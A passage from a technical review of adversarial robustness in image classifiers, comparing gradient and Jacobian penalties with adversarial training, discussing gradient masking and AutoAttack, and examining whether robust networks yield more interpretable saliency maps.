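The clipping brings every value back to within $\delta$ of the original. PGD is usually the stronger attack because it can follow the loss as it curves. An attacker can also aim either method at a particular wrong class by lowering the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

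In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its input gradients directly. In a transferred attack, the attacker builds altered images against a different network and then uses them on this one. These images often fool the second network too, but a network that resists transferred attacks may still fail against a white-box attack.

### The first-order link to adversarial training

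Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss an attack can find within distance $\delta$. To first order, that worst case has a simple formula. Write $g$ for the input gradient of the loss. Then

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\delta} \ell(x+v) \;\approx\; \ell(x) + \max_{\|v\|\le\delta} v^\top g \;=\; \ell(x) + \delta\,\|g\|_* ,$$

where the dual norm $\|g\|_*$ is the largest value of $v^\top g$ over all $v$ of length at most 1. Minimizing the right-hand side is ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient, and the penalty weight equals the size of the attack.

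The dual norm depends on how the attack measures distance. The table uses the input gradient from the earlier example, $g = (-0.7, 0.3)$, at probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1):

| Limit on the attack | Best first-order change | Norm to penalize | Value for $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value ($L_\infty$) | every value, by the sign of its gradient | sum of absolute entries ($L_1$) | 1.00 |
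| Euclidean length ($L_2$) | along the gradient | Euclidean length ($L_2$) | 0.76 |
| Total change over all values ($L_1$) | only the most sensitive value | largest entry ($L_\infty$) | 0.70 |

FGSM therefore solves the first-order problem exactly for an $L_\infty$ limit. With $\delta = 0.1$, it changes the input by (−0.1, 0.1), and the loss rises from 0.357 to 0.457 according to the formula. If the Jacobian stays constant, the true loss is 0.469. The difference comes from the curvature of the softmax and the loss.

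The $L_1$ norm may also help explain why images are so vulnerable. If a gradient of Euclidean length 1 is spread evenly over $d$ input values, its $L_1$ norm is $\sqrt{d}$, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019) showed that the $L_1$ norm of the gradient grows like $\sqrt{d}$ in networks with the usual random initial weights. This result applies at the start of training, and a penalty can change the gradient later.

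The fixed limit leads to a norm that is not squared, whereas most of the penalties so far are squared. Finlay and Oberman, in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive the squared form by letting the attacker go any distance at a price. The attacker now maximizes $\ell(x+v) - \|v\|^2/(2\delta)$, so $\delta$ sets how cheap distance is. Suppose the curvature of the loss is at most $C$ in every direction. A change of length $r$ then gains the attacker at most

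$$r\|g\|_* + \tfrac{C}{2}r^2 - \tfrac{1}{2\delta}r^2 .$$

This is largest at $r = \delta\|g\|_*/(1-\delta C)$, where it equals

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|g\|_*^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad \lambda = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta C}.$$

The squared penalty is therefore an upper bound on what the attacker can gain, provided that $\delta C < 1$. With $C = 5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.2, twice what the first-order formula gives. If $\delta$ rises to 0.2, $\delta C$ reaches 1 and the bound becomes infinite.

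Finlay and Oberman's paper contains two misprints that could mislead someone implementing the method. It gives the curvature term as $Cr^2$, but their result requires $\frac{1}{2}Cr^2$. For the attack with a fixed limit, it gives the penalty weight as $1/\delta$ instead of $\delta$, which would weaken the penalty as the attack grew stronger.

The curvature condition matters more than either misprint. A ReLU's slope jumps at its kink, so no finite $C$ satisfies the condition. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the ReLU networks that Finlay and Oberman trained.

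### Early experiments

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the loss-gradient penalty in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They compared the penalty with FGSM adversarial training at $\delta = 0.3$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

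The penalized networks did best against FGSM images transferred from other networks when the perturbations were large. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for perturbations up to 0.3, the size used in its training. But the penalized networks looked vulnerable to direct attacks, and images built to fool them also fooled all the other networks. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results against direct attacks and most transferred ones.

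Ross and Doshi-Velez conclude that the penalty increases robustness at least as much as adversarial training does. Their accuracy figures support this only for transferred one-step attacks. They chose the penalty weight based on the network's accuracy on transferred FGSM images, which favours the kind of robustness they found. For some of the stronger attacks, they evaluated robustness with a study of human judgements instead of accuracy.

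Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, penalized the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries in three ReLU networks trained on MNIST, then attacked the networks directly with FGSM at a perturbation size of 0.3. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 50 increased accuracy under attack from 23 to 45 per cent in one convolutional network, from 3 to 6 per cent in another, and from 14 to 30 per cent in a fully connected one. Accuracy on clean digits stayed about the same. They call the result "clearly not enough", and FGSM is an easy attack to withstand.

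They also added a penalty to adversarial training. For the fully connected network it raised accuracy under FGSM from 95.5 to 97.3 per cent at the best penalty weight, while for one of the convolutional networks it lowered accuracy from 98.7 to 97.8 per cent. To save time, they replaced the full penalty with one on the gradient of the sum of all outputs. This gradient is zero for probabilities, which always add up to one, and for logits it measures only the change they all share, which does not affect the prediction. These runs therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a smaller Jacobian.

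*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) applied the Frobenius penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training. Finlay and Oberman reviewed this and similar work in 2019, judged the evidence mixed, and found no input-gradient penalty that could compete with multi-step adversarial training.

Hoffman and colleagues reported stronger results for the Jacobian penalty. On MNIST, it protected against random noise better than weight decay or dropout did. Networks trained with it also did better than their adversarially trained network under PGD and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. They found that the penalty could typically double the size of the change needed to fool a network, with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

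The comparison with adversarial training was undemanding because the training images contained FGSM changes of at most 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels, while the PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 32 grey levels. Hoffman and colleagues also chose the penalty weight partly for its performance on noisy digits. They reused that weight on CIFAR-10, where the gains against noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack persisted. When they combined the penalty with adversarial training, the results under strong PGD attacks were mixed.

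On ImageNet, Hoffman and colleagues tried three penalty weights, with one run each. The penalty improved resistance to both attacks but produced no visible gain against random noise. They suggest that the network already tolerated noise well, but the high dimension of the input may also explain the result. With 150,528 dimensions, a random change typically moves a logit about 388 times less than the worst change of the same length, so noise has to be very large before it causes errors. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has a total length of about 39, compared with 6 for an attack that changes every value by 4/255. At that distance, the derivative at the original image may describe the network poorly.

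### Gradient masking

A gradient attack and a smoothness penalty both rely on derivatives at or near the data, so gradient masking can mislead both. In gradient masking, a network's gradient is small at the data even though misclassified inputs lie close by, so the network can have a low penalty and withstand the attack without being robust.

The steep ramp from the comparison with Lipschitz constraints is a minimal example. The function is 0 up to $x = 0.01$ and rises to 1 at $x = 0.02$, and the predicted class changes at 0.015. At the training point $x = 0$ the gradient is zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. PGD does the same if it starts there. If it starts at a random point within 0.03, it succeeds one time in three, when that point is past the class boundary or on the slope leading up to it. Trying every change up to 0.03 would always succeed.

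Large logits can also hide the gradient. Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature, such as 50, and removes the division afterwards. If the correct class's logit led by 4 during training, it now leads by 200. The other class then has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. The input gradient of the loss, $J^\top(p-y)$, is therefore also zero, however steeply the logits change with the input.

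Ross and Doshi-Velez found that on MNIST and notMNIST, FGSM usually returned the original images when applied to distilled networks, but images built against other networks easily fooled the distilled ones. A targeted attack also exposed the weakness, because the error relative to a wrong target class is large. Hoffman and colleagues found that a network distilled at a temperature of 100 looked robust at first but was fragile once they restored the temperature in the attack.

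The loss-gradient penalty has a milder form of the same problem, since larger logits can shrink it without widening the margin.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD against an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, and the network still classified 0.25 per cent of them correctly. The $L_1$ norm of the gradient averaged 0.03 on those images, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. A stronger set of attacks fooled the network on all of these images, even though their small gradients had made them look safe.

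That set was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. As *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts, many defences had by then turned out to depend on masked gradients, and researchers needed a test that did not rely on each team tuning its own attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four main components:

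- PGD with automatic step sizes, using the cross-entropy loss.
- The same method aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss based on ratios of logit differences. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change this loss.
- FAB, which searches for the nearest point on the boundary between classes.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and needs no gradients.

AutoAttack runs several attacks, and an image counts as safe only if it survives all of them. Accuracy can therefore be much lower than under PGD alone. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network kept 51.3 per cent accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack, both with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

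Much of the evidence for derivative penalties comes from weaker tests. Hoffman and colleagues used a Carlini–Wagner attack that they had not tuned carefully. It failed on some images at any distance, although an attack with no distance limit should eventually succeed on every image, so the robustness they measured may be too high. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalizes the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which is the slope of the steepest logit. It reports gains in accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but it measures robustness with FGSM and PGD, so masking could explain the gain in robustness.

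### Finlay and Oberman's comparison

To account for gradient masking, Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 images per dataset with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the gradient-free Boundary attack, and LogBarrier, which does not depend on the gradient at the original image. For each image, they kept the misclassified example closest to the original. PGD found the closest example for most images, but another attack did better on a significant portion, so using PGD alone would have overstated the robustness.

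These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 for attacks with an $L_\infty$ limit. The penalty is the squared $L_1$ norm that matches this limit:

| Training | Clean (%) | Under attack at 2/255 (%) | Under attack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 93.55 | 75.08 | 29.59 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 |
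| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 |

The penalty clearly helps, with the stronger version raising accuracy at 8/255 from 1 to 41 per cent. But Finlay and Oberman's claim that adversarial training was only about 5 per cent better does not match the table, where the gap at 8/255 is 12.7 percentage points. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 was also more accurate than both penalized networks in every column, including the one for unaltered images. The penalty's remaining advantage was that it took half the training time or less.

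The penalty looked better against attacks with an $L_2$ limit. With a penalty weight of 1, attackers had to move an average image by 0.81 to fool the network, compared with 0.74 for the network adversarially trained at 8/255. However, the penalty was suited to $L_2$ attacks, while the adversarial training had used $L_\infty$ attacks. At higher clean accuracy, adversarial training at 2/255 was again ahead, with a distance of 0.66 and an error of 6.2 per cent on unaltered images. A penalty weight of 0.1 gave a distance of 0.63 and an error of 8.0 per cent.

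For ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman report top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses. The stronger penalty raised this accuracy from 9.8 to 47.2 per cent under attacks of size 2/255, but only from 1.1 to 4.1 per cent at 8/255. It lowered clean accuracy from 93.1 to 89.7 per cent. They did not adversarially train a network on ImageNet because it would have taken too long.

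As another check for masking, they used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The vote has a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on any attack. At an $L_2$ distance of 0.5, it certified 37 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for the penalized network and 8 per cent for the ordinary one. Networks that other researchers had trained for randomized smoothing reached 43 and 57 per cent. The increase over the ordinary network is good evidence that the penalty made the network smoother on average around each image. However, the guarantee applies only to the vote, so the network's own predictions could still have narrow weak spots.

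### Penalizing curvature

The first-order formula fails when the gradient changes within the distance an attacker can cover. One remedy is to penalize that change directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, with a method called CURE. It compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short step away,

$$\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

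where $z$ is a unit vector based on the signs of the input gradient. For a small step $h$ this is about $h^2\|Hz\|_2^2$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. It measures curvature along the direction an FGSM attack would take.

A loss can be perfectly straight and still steep, so low curvature is not enough on its own. Local linearity regularization (LLR), from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* by Qin and colleagues (2019), deals with both. Its main term is the largest error of the first-order prediction within the attack limit:

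$$\gamma(x) = \max_{\|v\|\le\delta}\big|\,\ell(x+v)-\ell(x)-v^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\,\big| .$$

The loss anywhere within the limit is at most $\ell(x) + |v^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)| + \gamma(x)$, so LLR also penalizes the size of the gradient term at the worst $v$. If the ramp's output is the loss and $\delta$ is 0.03, every gradient penalty is zero at $x = 0$. CURE is also zero there, because a zero gradient gives no direction along which to measure curvature. But $\gamma$ is 1, so LLR detects the ramp. LLR requires an inner search for the worst $v$, much like the one in adversarial training. Qin and colleagues reported that LLR reached 47 per cent accuracy on ImageNet under strong white-box attacks at 4/255.

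Local linearity also matters for single-step adversarial training, which takes little compute. Training only on FGSM images can suddenly produce a network that resists FGSM but no other attack, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured one such network at 52 per cent accuracy under FGSM and 9.8 per cent under 100 steps of PGD. The loss had become so curved near each image that a single large step no longer reached the point of highest loss.

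GradAlign, a penalty by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, counters this by keeping the input gradient at an image aligned with the gradient at a random point nearby. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack accuracies for a small residual network on CIFAR-10:

| One-step adversarial training | 8/255 (%) | 12/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
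|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 43.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 44.82 | 30.05 | 19.60 |
| FGSM with added noise (N-FGSM) | 44.43 | 30.32 | 19.06 |

Local linearity helps prevent the collapse, but a penalty isn't the only way to get this benefit. GradAlign prevented the collapse at 12/255 and 16/255. Adding noise to the training images before the FGSM step worked just as well and required no second derivatives.

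### Smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues revisited the plain gradient penalty and argued that earlier work had failed largely because of ReLU. They trained a Swin transformer, an image classifier with smooth activation functions, only on unaltered images. They penalized the unsquared $L_1$ norm of the loss's input gradient, using double backpropagation.

They weighted the loss by 0.8 and the penalty, which already includes the attack size of 4/255, by 1.2. Dividing both weights by 0.8 shows that they minimized the first-order worst-case loss for an attack of 6/255, 1.5 times the size they tested. This fits the quadratic-cost formula, in which curvature also raises the weight above its first-order value.

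| Training | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial (3-step PGD, 4/255) | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

Accuracy under attack was measured with AutoAttack. Against attacks of size 4/255, training with the penalty reached 92 per cent of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, took 63 per cent of the time per batch, and gave slightly higher clean accuracy. At 1/255 the two methods had almost equal robust accuracy, though adversarial training might have done better there if it had trained on smaller attacks. Raising the penalty's weight to 1.4 and lowering the loss's weight to 0.6 brought robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5 per cent and reduced clean accuracy to about 76.2 per cent.

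The checks for masking are more thorough than in any of the earlier studies. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success by 0.02 percentage points, and adding two more attacks raised it by 0.08. PGD with 100 steps left 54 per cent accuracy, only 2.4 points above AutoAttack. Images transferred from the adversarially trained network were less effective, leaving 63.6 per cent. If gradients were masked, one would expect transferred images to be more effective, since they don't depend on the defended network's own gradient. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the attack grew larger.

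To isolate the role of the activation function, they took a trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with one of two smooth alternatives, GELU or SiLU, and fine-tuned each version for three epochs. They then trained copies with the penalty and with adversarial training:

| Training | Activation | Clean (%) | AutoAttack at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| | GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
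| | SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| | GELU | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| | SiLU | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points to robust accuracy under the penalty but only one point under adversarial training. The penalized ReLU network also lost most of its accuracy on unaltered images, so it had failed to learn the task.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the penalty is not differentiable in a ReLU network, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce it. With smooth activations, double backpropagation includes a curvature term that ReLU units lack, so training can also lower the penalty by shifting units to where their slope is smaller. In a ReLU network, a strong penalty may flatten the whole network before training finds a better arrangement of the kinks.

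ReLU networks may still benefit, since the experiment tested only one penalty strength, and Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks gained a good deal from a finite-difference penalty, which smooths some of the jumps. Even smooth networks collapsed unless training used an adaptive method such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, and started with a very low learning rate. Earlier failures may therefore have had several causes.

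The remaining gap to adversarial training seems to come from how the networks behave away from the data. At the original images, the two robust Swin transformers had the same average gradient length, 0.31, and nearly the same curvature. Along the path of an attack, the penalized network's gradient, curvature and loss grew faster than those of the adversarially trained network, and its average departure from local linearity was about twice as large. A penalty at the training images does not directly enforce smoothness at the far end of an attack.

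Moving the penalty to altered images made little difference. Applying it to images with Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy from 51.7 to 52.0 per cent. Fine-tuning the adversarially trained network with the penalty on attacked images raised its robust accuracy from 56.1 to 56.5 per cent.

Training can also make a network more robust without constraining the size of its gradients. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues instead trained the network so that the gradients of its likely classes lined up with the edges in the image. It kept 35.0 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60 per cent of the accuracy achieved with adversarial training.

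On CIFAR-10, with an attack limit of 8/255, the network trained with the penalty had 39.6 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.1 per cent for three-step adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was much higher, at 77.7 per cent compared with 69.8 per cent. But this adversarial baseline looks weak, because the one-step methods in the GradAlign comparison reached 43 to 45 per cent accuracy under attack with the same type of network and attack limit.

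Adversarial training also still led on ImageNet in 2024. The best network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured was a larger Swin transformer that Liu and colleagues had trained adversarially. It scored 78.5 per cent on unaltered images and 59.6 per cent under AutoAttack at 4/255. The gradient-penalized network scored 51.6 per cent under the same attack, though part of the eight-point gap comes from the difference in size. The ImageNet result for the penalty comes from one group's tests of its own networks. The group used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, but did not design one specifically for gradient-penalized networks. Such an attack could lower the 51.6 per cent.

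## Effects on the interpretability of gradients

The input gradient used in adversarial attacks can also be used to explain a network's output. Plotted as an image, called a saliency map, it shows which pixels would change the output most if altered slightly. Saliency maps from ordinary networks often look like static, while those from networks trained with a gradient penalty tend to contain recognisable shapes. Several groups have taken this as a sign that the penalty makes networks easier to interpret.

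### Drawing a saliency map

To draw a saliency map, one chooses a single output, such as the logit of the predicted class, and computes its gradient with respect to the input in one backward pass. A simple version takes the absolute value of each gradient entry, combines the colour channels of each pixel, and rescales the result so that the largest value is white. Because the rescaling removes the gradient's overall size, a penalty that only halved every entry would leave the map unchanged. Any visible difference therefore comes from a change in the relative sizes of the entries.

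The map depends on which output is differentiated. With the example Jacobian and logits of (2, 1, 0), the gradient of the winning logit is (2, 0), so the map would highlight only the first pixel. The gradient of the winning class's log-probability is (0.76, −0.33). Its second entry is negative because raising the second pixel raises the other two logits, which lowers the winning class's probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that the gradient of the loss is the same vector with the opposite sign. The gradient of the probability has the same direction as that of the log-probability, so the probability, log-probability and loss all give the same map after rescaling.

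With ordinary training, part of an input-gradient map depends on the network's random initial weights. The corner pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are almost always black. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel's value, so it is zero when the pixel is black. In a fully connected network without weight decay, the weights on a pixel that is black in every training image keep their initial values, which appear in the map as speckle. The speckle reflects the network's actual sensitivity, since brightening that pixel would change the output. A gradient penalty shrinks these weights because they add to the input gradient without helping the network fit the data.

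*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba et al., 2025) attributes the noise in these explanations to sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels. The gradient can change abruptly at the boundaries between the network's linear pieces.

A common remedy for a noisy gradient map is to smooth it. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the image. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez object that smoothing may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels, which an attacker could exploit. A gradient penalty avoids this problem because it changes the network rather than the map.

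### Clarity, local accuracy and reasons

A saliency map can look clear to people, describe the network's local behaviour correctly, or show the reasons for a decision. Each of these properties needs its own evidence.

Whether a map looks clear is a matter for human judgement. Local accuracy is a mathematical property. A raw gradient is exact for very small input changes, however noisy it looks, so a penalty can only increase the distance over which it stays accurate. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work this out for a single unit $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$:

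$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \;\le\; \sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\| .$$

The map changes slowly if the activation function has little curvature and the weights are small. Finlay and Oberman's measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that a penalty also makes the map change more slowly in deep networks. Their stronger penalty reduced the first-order error near the images by a factor of about 90, but the average gradient by a factor of only about 9.

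A gradient map can be locally accurate and still not show why a network made its decision. In the earlier tanh network with $w = 10$, the output at $x = 0.5$ is almost exactly 2, and its slope is only 0.004. Setting $x$ to zero would reduce the output to zero, yet judging by the gradient alone, $x$ hardly matters. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, notes the same limitation in classifiers, whose input gradients can become too small to be informative far from the boundary between classes.

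Researchers call a saliency map faithful if it shows what the network relies on. They test this by removing pixels and measuring how the prediction changes. The result depends on how they remove the pixels. Replacing them with grey, for example, produces an image unlike those in the training set, so the prediction may change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the removed pixels mattered.

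### Ross and Doshi-Velez's evidence

Ross and Doshi-Velez compared input-gradient maps from ordinary, distilled, adversarially trained and gradient-penalized networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST. The penalized networks' maps looked smoother and made more sense as descriptions of what would change the prediction. Adversarial training gave only a slight improvement. Ross and Doshi-Velez say they "cannot make any quantitative claims" from these maps. One of their two penalties targeted the exact gradient shown in the maps, so smoother maps would be expected with that penalty.

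They also ran a pilot study with 11 people, who each saw 30 altered digits, one for each combination of ten original digits and three networks. The attack had changed each image until the network classified it as a chosen target digit. The subjects did not know the original digit. They gave the two most plausible answers for a reasonable classifier, or wrote that no digit was plausible.

| Subjects' answers | Ordinary network (%) | Gradient penalty (%) | Distilled network (%) |
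|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: target was first answer | 2.0 | 16.4 | 0.0 |
| MNIST: reasonable mistake | 26.0 | 41.8 | 23.5 |
| SVHN: target was first answer | 40.0 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| SVHN: reasonable mistake | 63.3 | 81.5 | 25.4 |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the subject gave the target as either answer or found the image unrecognisable. On this measure, the difference between the penalized and ordinary networks had a p-value of 0.07 for MNIST and 0.08 for SVHN, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The samples were also small. The figures in the first MNIST row are consistent with one image out of 50 for the ordinary network and nine out of 55 for the penalized one. The study did not include adversarial training, so it cannot support the visual impression that the penalty gives clearer gradients than adversarial training does.

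In written comments on a grid of altered MNIST digits, subjects described many of the penalized network's images as "actually fairly convincing". They thought simple noise was enough to fool the other two networks.

The study asked subjects to rate altered images, but did not test whether saliency maps helped them predict or understand a network's decisions. The ratings are only indirect evidence of how interpretable the gradients are. The attacks follow input gradients, so a convincing fake suggests that those gradients point towards features people recognise. The MNIST result also has a simpler explanation, because the attack kept changing pixels until the network predicted the target class or the distortion reached a limit. It would therefore have altered images more heavily for a network that was harder to fool.

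### Alignment between image and gradient

If robust networks have clearer gradients, there should be a reason. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for one in how closely the gradient resembles the image. They define alignment as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x^\top \nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

where $f$ is the score of the predicted class. This is the length of the image vector multiplied by the cosine of its angle to the gradient, ignoring the sign.

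For a linear classifier with two classes, alignment equals the margin. Suppose the sign of the score $z^\top x$ decides the class. The gradient is then $z$ everywhere. An input change of length $r$ can change the score by at most $r\|z\|$, and the score must change by $|z^\top x|$ to reach the boundary. The margin is therefore $|z^\top x|/\|z\|$, which is also the formula for alignment. For the input (3, 4), a classifier with $z = (1, 0)$ has a margin of 3. If $z = (0.6, 0.8)$, which points in the same direction as the input, the margin is 5, the largest possible for this input. Multiplying $z$ by a nonzero constant doesn't change the margin or the alignment.

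The margin and the alignment are no longer equal when the score includes a constant. With $z = (1, 0)$ and a constant of −3, the boundary passes through the input (3, 4), so the margin is zero, but the alignment is still 3. Biases have a similar effect in ReLU networks. Etmann and colleagues show that each logit is the product of the image and the gradient plus a term from the biases. Without biases, a first-order estimate of the margin equals the alignment if one computes the alignment from the difference between the two closest logits.

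To test the relationship in real networks, they trained networks with the loss-gradient penalty at different strengths, using 16 networks on MNIST and seven penalty weights on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance an attack needed to succeed, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

The relationship was much weaker for individual images. Within one MNIST network, images with larger margins had higher alignment, but there was no visible correlation within any of the trained ImageNet networks. One therefore cannot judge how robustly a photograph is classified from how closely its map resembles it. The rise in the median might come partly from smoothness alone, since photographs and smooth maps both vary slowly from pixel to pixel and can have a large inner product without showing the same object.

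Alignment is also an imperfect measure of clarity, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge. On MNIST the background pixels are zero, so they add nothing to the inner product. If a map correctly marks where an extra stroke would turn a 3 into an 8, the mark lowers alignment because it increases the gradient's norm without adding to the inner product. Alignment also depends on the image's encoding, such as the choice of colour space.

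### Training for clear gradients

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the reverse direction. They trained networks to have clear gradients and then measured whether the networks were robust. Their objective was

$$\ell \;-\; \lambda_d \cos\big(\nabla_x f_y,\, I(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_m \|\nabla_x f_y\|_2 ,$$

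where $f_y$ is the correct class's logit and $I(x)$ is a target map. The cosine term turns the gradient towards the target, and the last term keeps it small.

The targets came from another network, either an ordinary one or one with adversarial training. Some were plain gradients. Others were SmoothGrad maps, averaged over 50 noisy copies of the image, with values close to the mean set to zero. As a control, Noack and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the SmoothGrad maps from the robust network, which destroyed their shapes. The table gives accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit:

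| Training | MNIST at 0.2 (%) | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.3 | 95.0 | 0.7 |
| Jacobian penalty | 60.6 | 85.4 | 32.3 |
| SmoothGrad targets, ordinary network | 56.0 | 84.4 | 28.0 |
| Shuffled SmoothGrad targets, robust network | 54.4 | 85.7 | 29.2 |
| Plain gradient targets, robust network | 64.0 | 85.4 | 39.9 |
| SmoothGrad targets, robust network | 66.9 | 85.7 | 46.6 |
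| Adversarial training (source of robust targets) | 73.0 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

Even shuffled targets made the networks far more robust than ordinary training did. Shuffled targets carry no usable shapes, so this gain probably comes from keeping the gradient small. Intact maps from a robust network added another 17 points on CIFAR-10. Gradient size cannot explain this additional gain, because the Jacobian penalty gave smaller Jacobian norms and less robustness. In a further MNIST experiment, shuffling more of the pixels reduced both gradient size and robustness.

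Noack and colleagues conclude that interpretability is crucial for robustness. Their results would be explained equally well if the targets pass on what the robust network has learned. They reply that SmoothGrad targets worked better than plain gradients, and that on MNIST the new network sometimes withstood large attacks better than the robust network did. But the SmoothGrad maps still came from the robust network. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network did no better than shuffled maps, though they were also less clear than the robust network's maps. No one rated the clarity of any map, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of clarity from the effect of the maps' origin.

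The experiment in which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues aligned gradients with image edges is better evidence because it used no targets from a robust network. The trained network was still much more robust than one trained ordinarily. Alignment with edges is a crude form of interpretability, but the result suggests that the pattern of a gradient can matter for robustness.

### Changing the map without changing the predictions

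Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection to maps of logits. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to every logit:

$$\frac{e^{f_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{f_k + g}} = \frac{e^g\, e^{f_c}}{e^g \sum_k e^{f_k}} = p_c ,$$

$$\nabla_x (f_c + g) = \nabla_x f_c + \nabla_x g .$$

The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit can take any value. In the example, adding $g = -2x_1 + 3x_2$ changes the winning logit's gradient from (2, 0) to (0, 3), so the map highlights only the second pixel instead of only the first.

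*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner, whatever the class of the image. Heatmaps computed from its probabilities were the same as before the alteration.

The objection does not apply to gradients of the probabilities, the log-probabilities, the loss or the difference between two logits, because $g$ cancels before differentiation. It therefore does not affect the maps that Ross and Doshi-Velez drew, which used log-probabilities. Noack and colleagues trained the gradient of a single logit, so the network could have matched the target map by adding a shared function to all the logits, without changing its predictions. Since robustness did improve, this cannot have been the only effect of training.

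The loss-gradient penalty is unaffected by any slope that all the logits share, so it cannot remove misleading patterns of this kind from a logit map. The Jacobian penalty does determine the shared slope, because over all choices of $g$ it is smallest when the rows of the Jacobian average to zero. The example's first row then becomes (1.67, −0.67), which is the class's slope minus the average slope.

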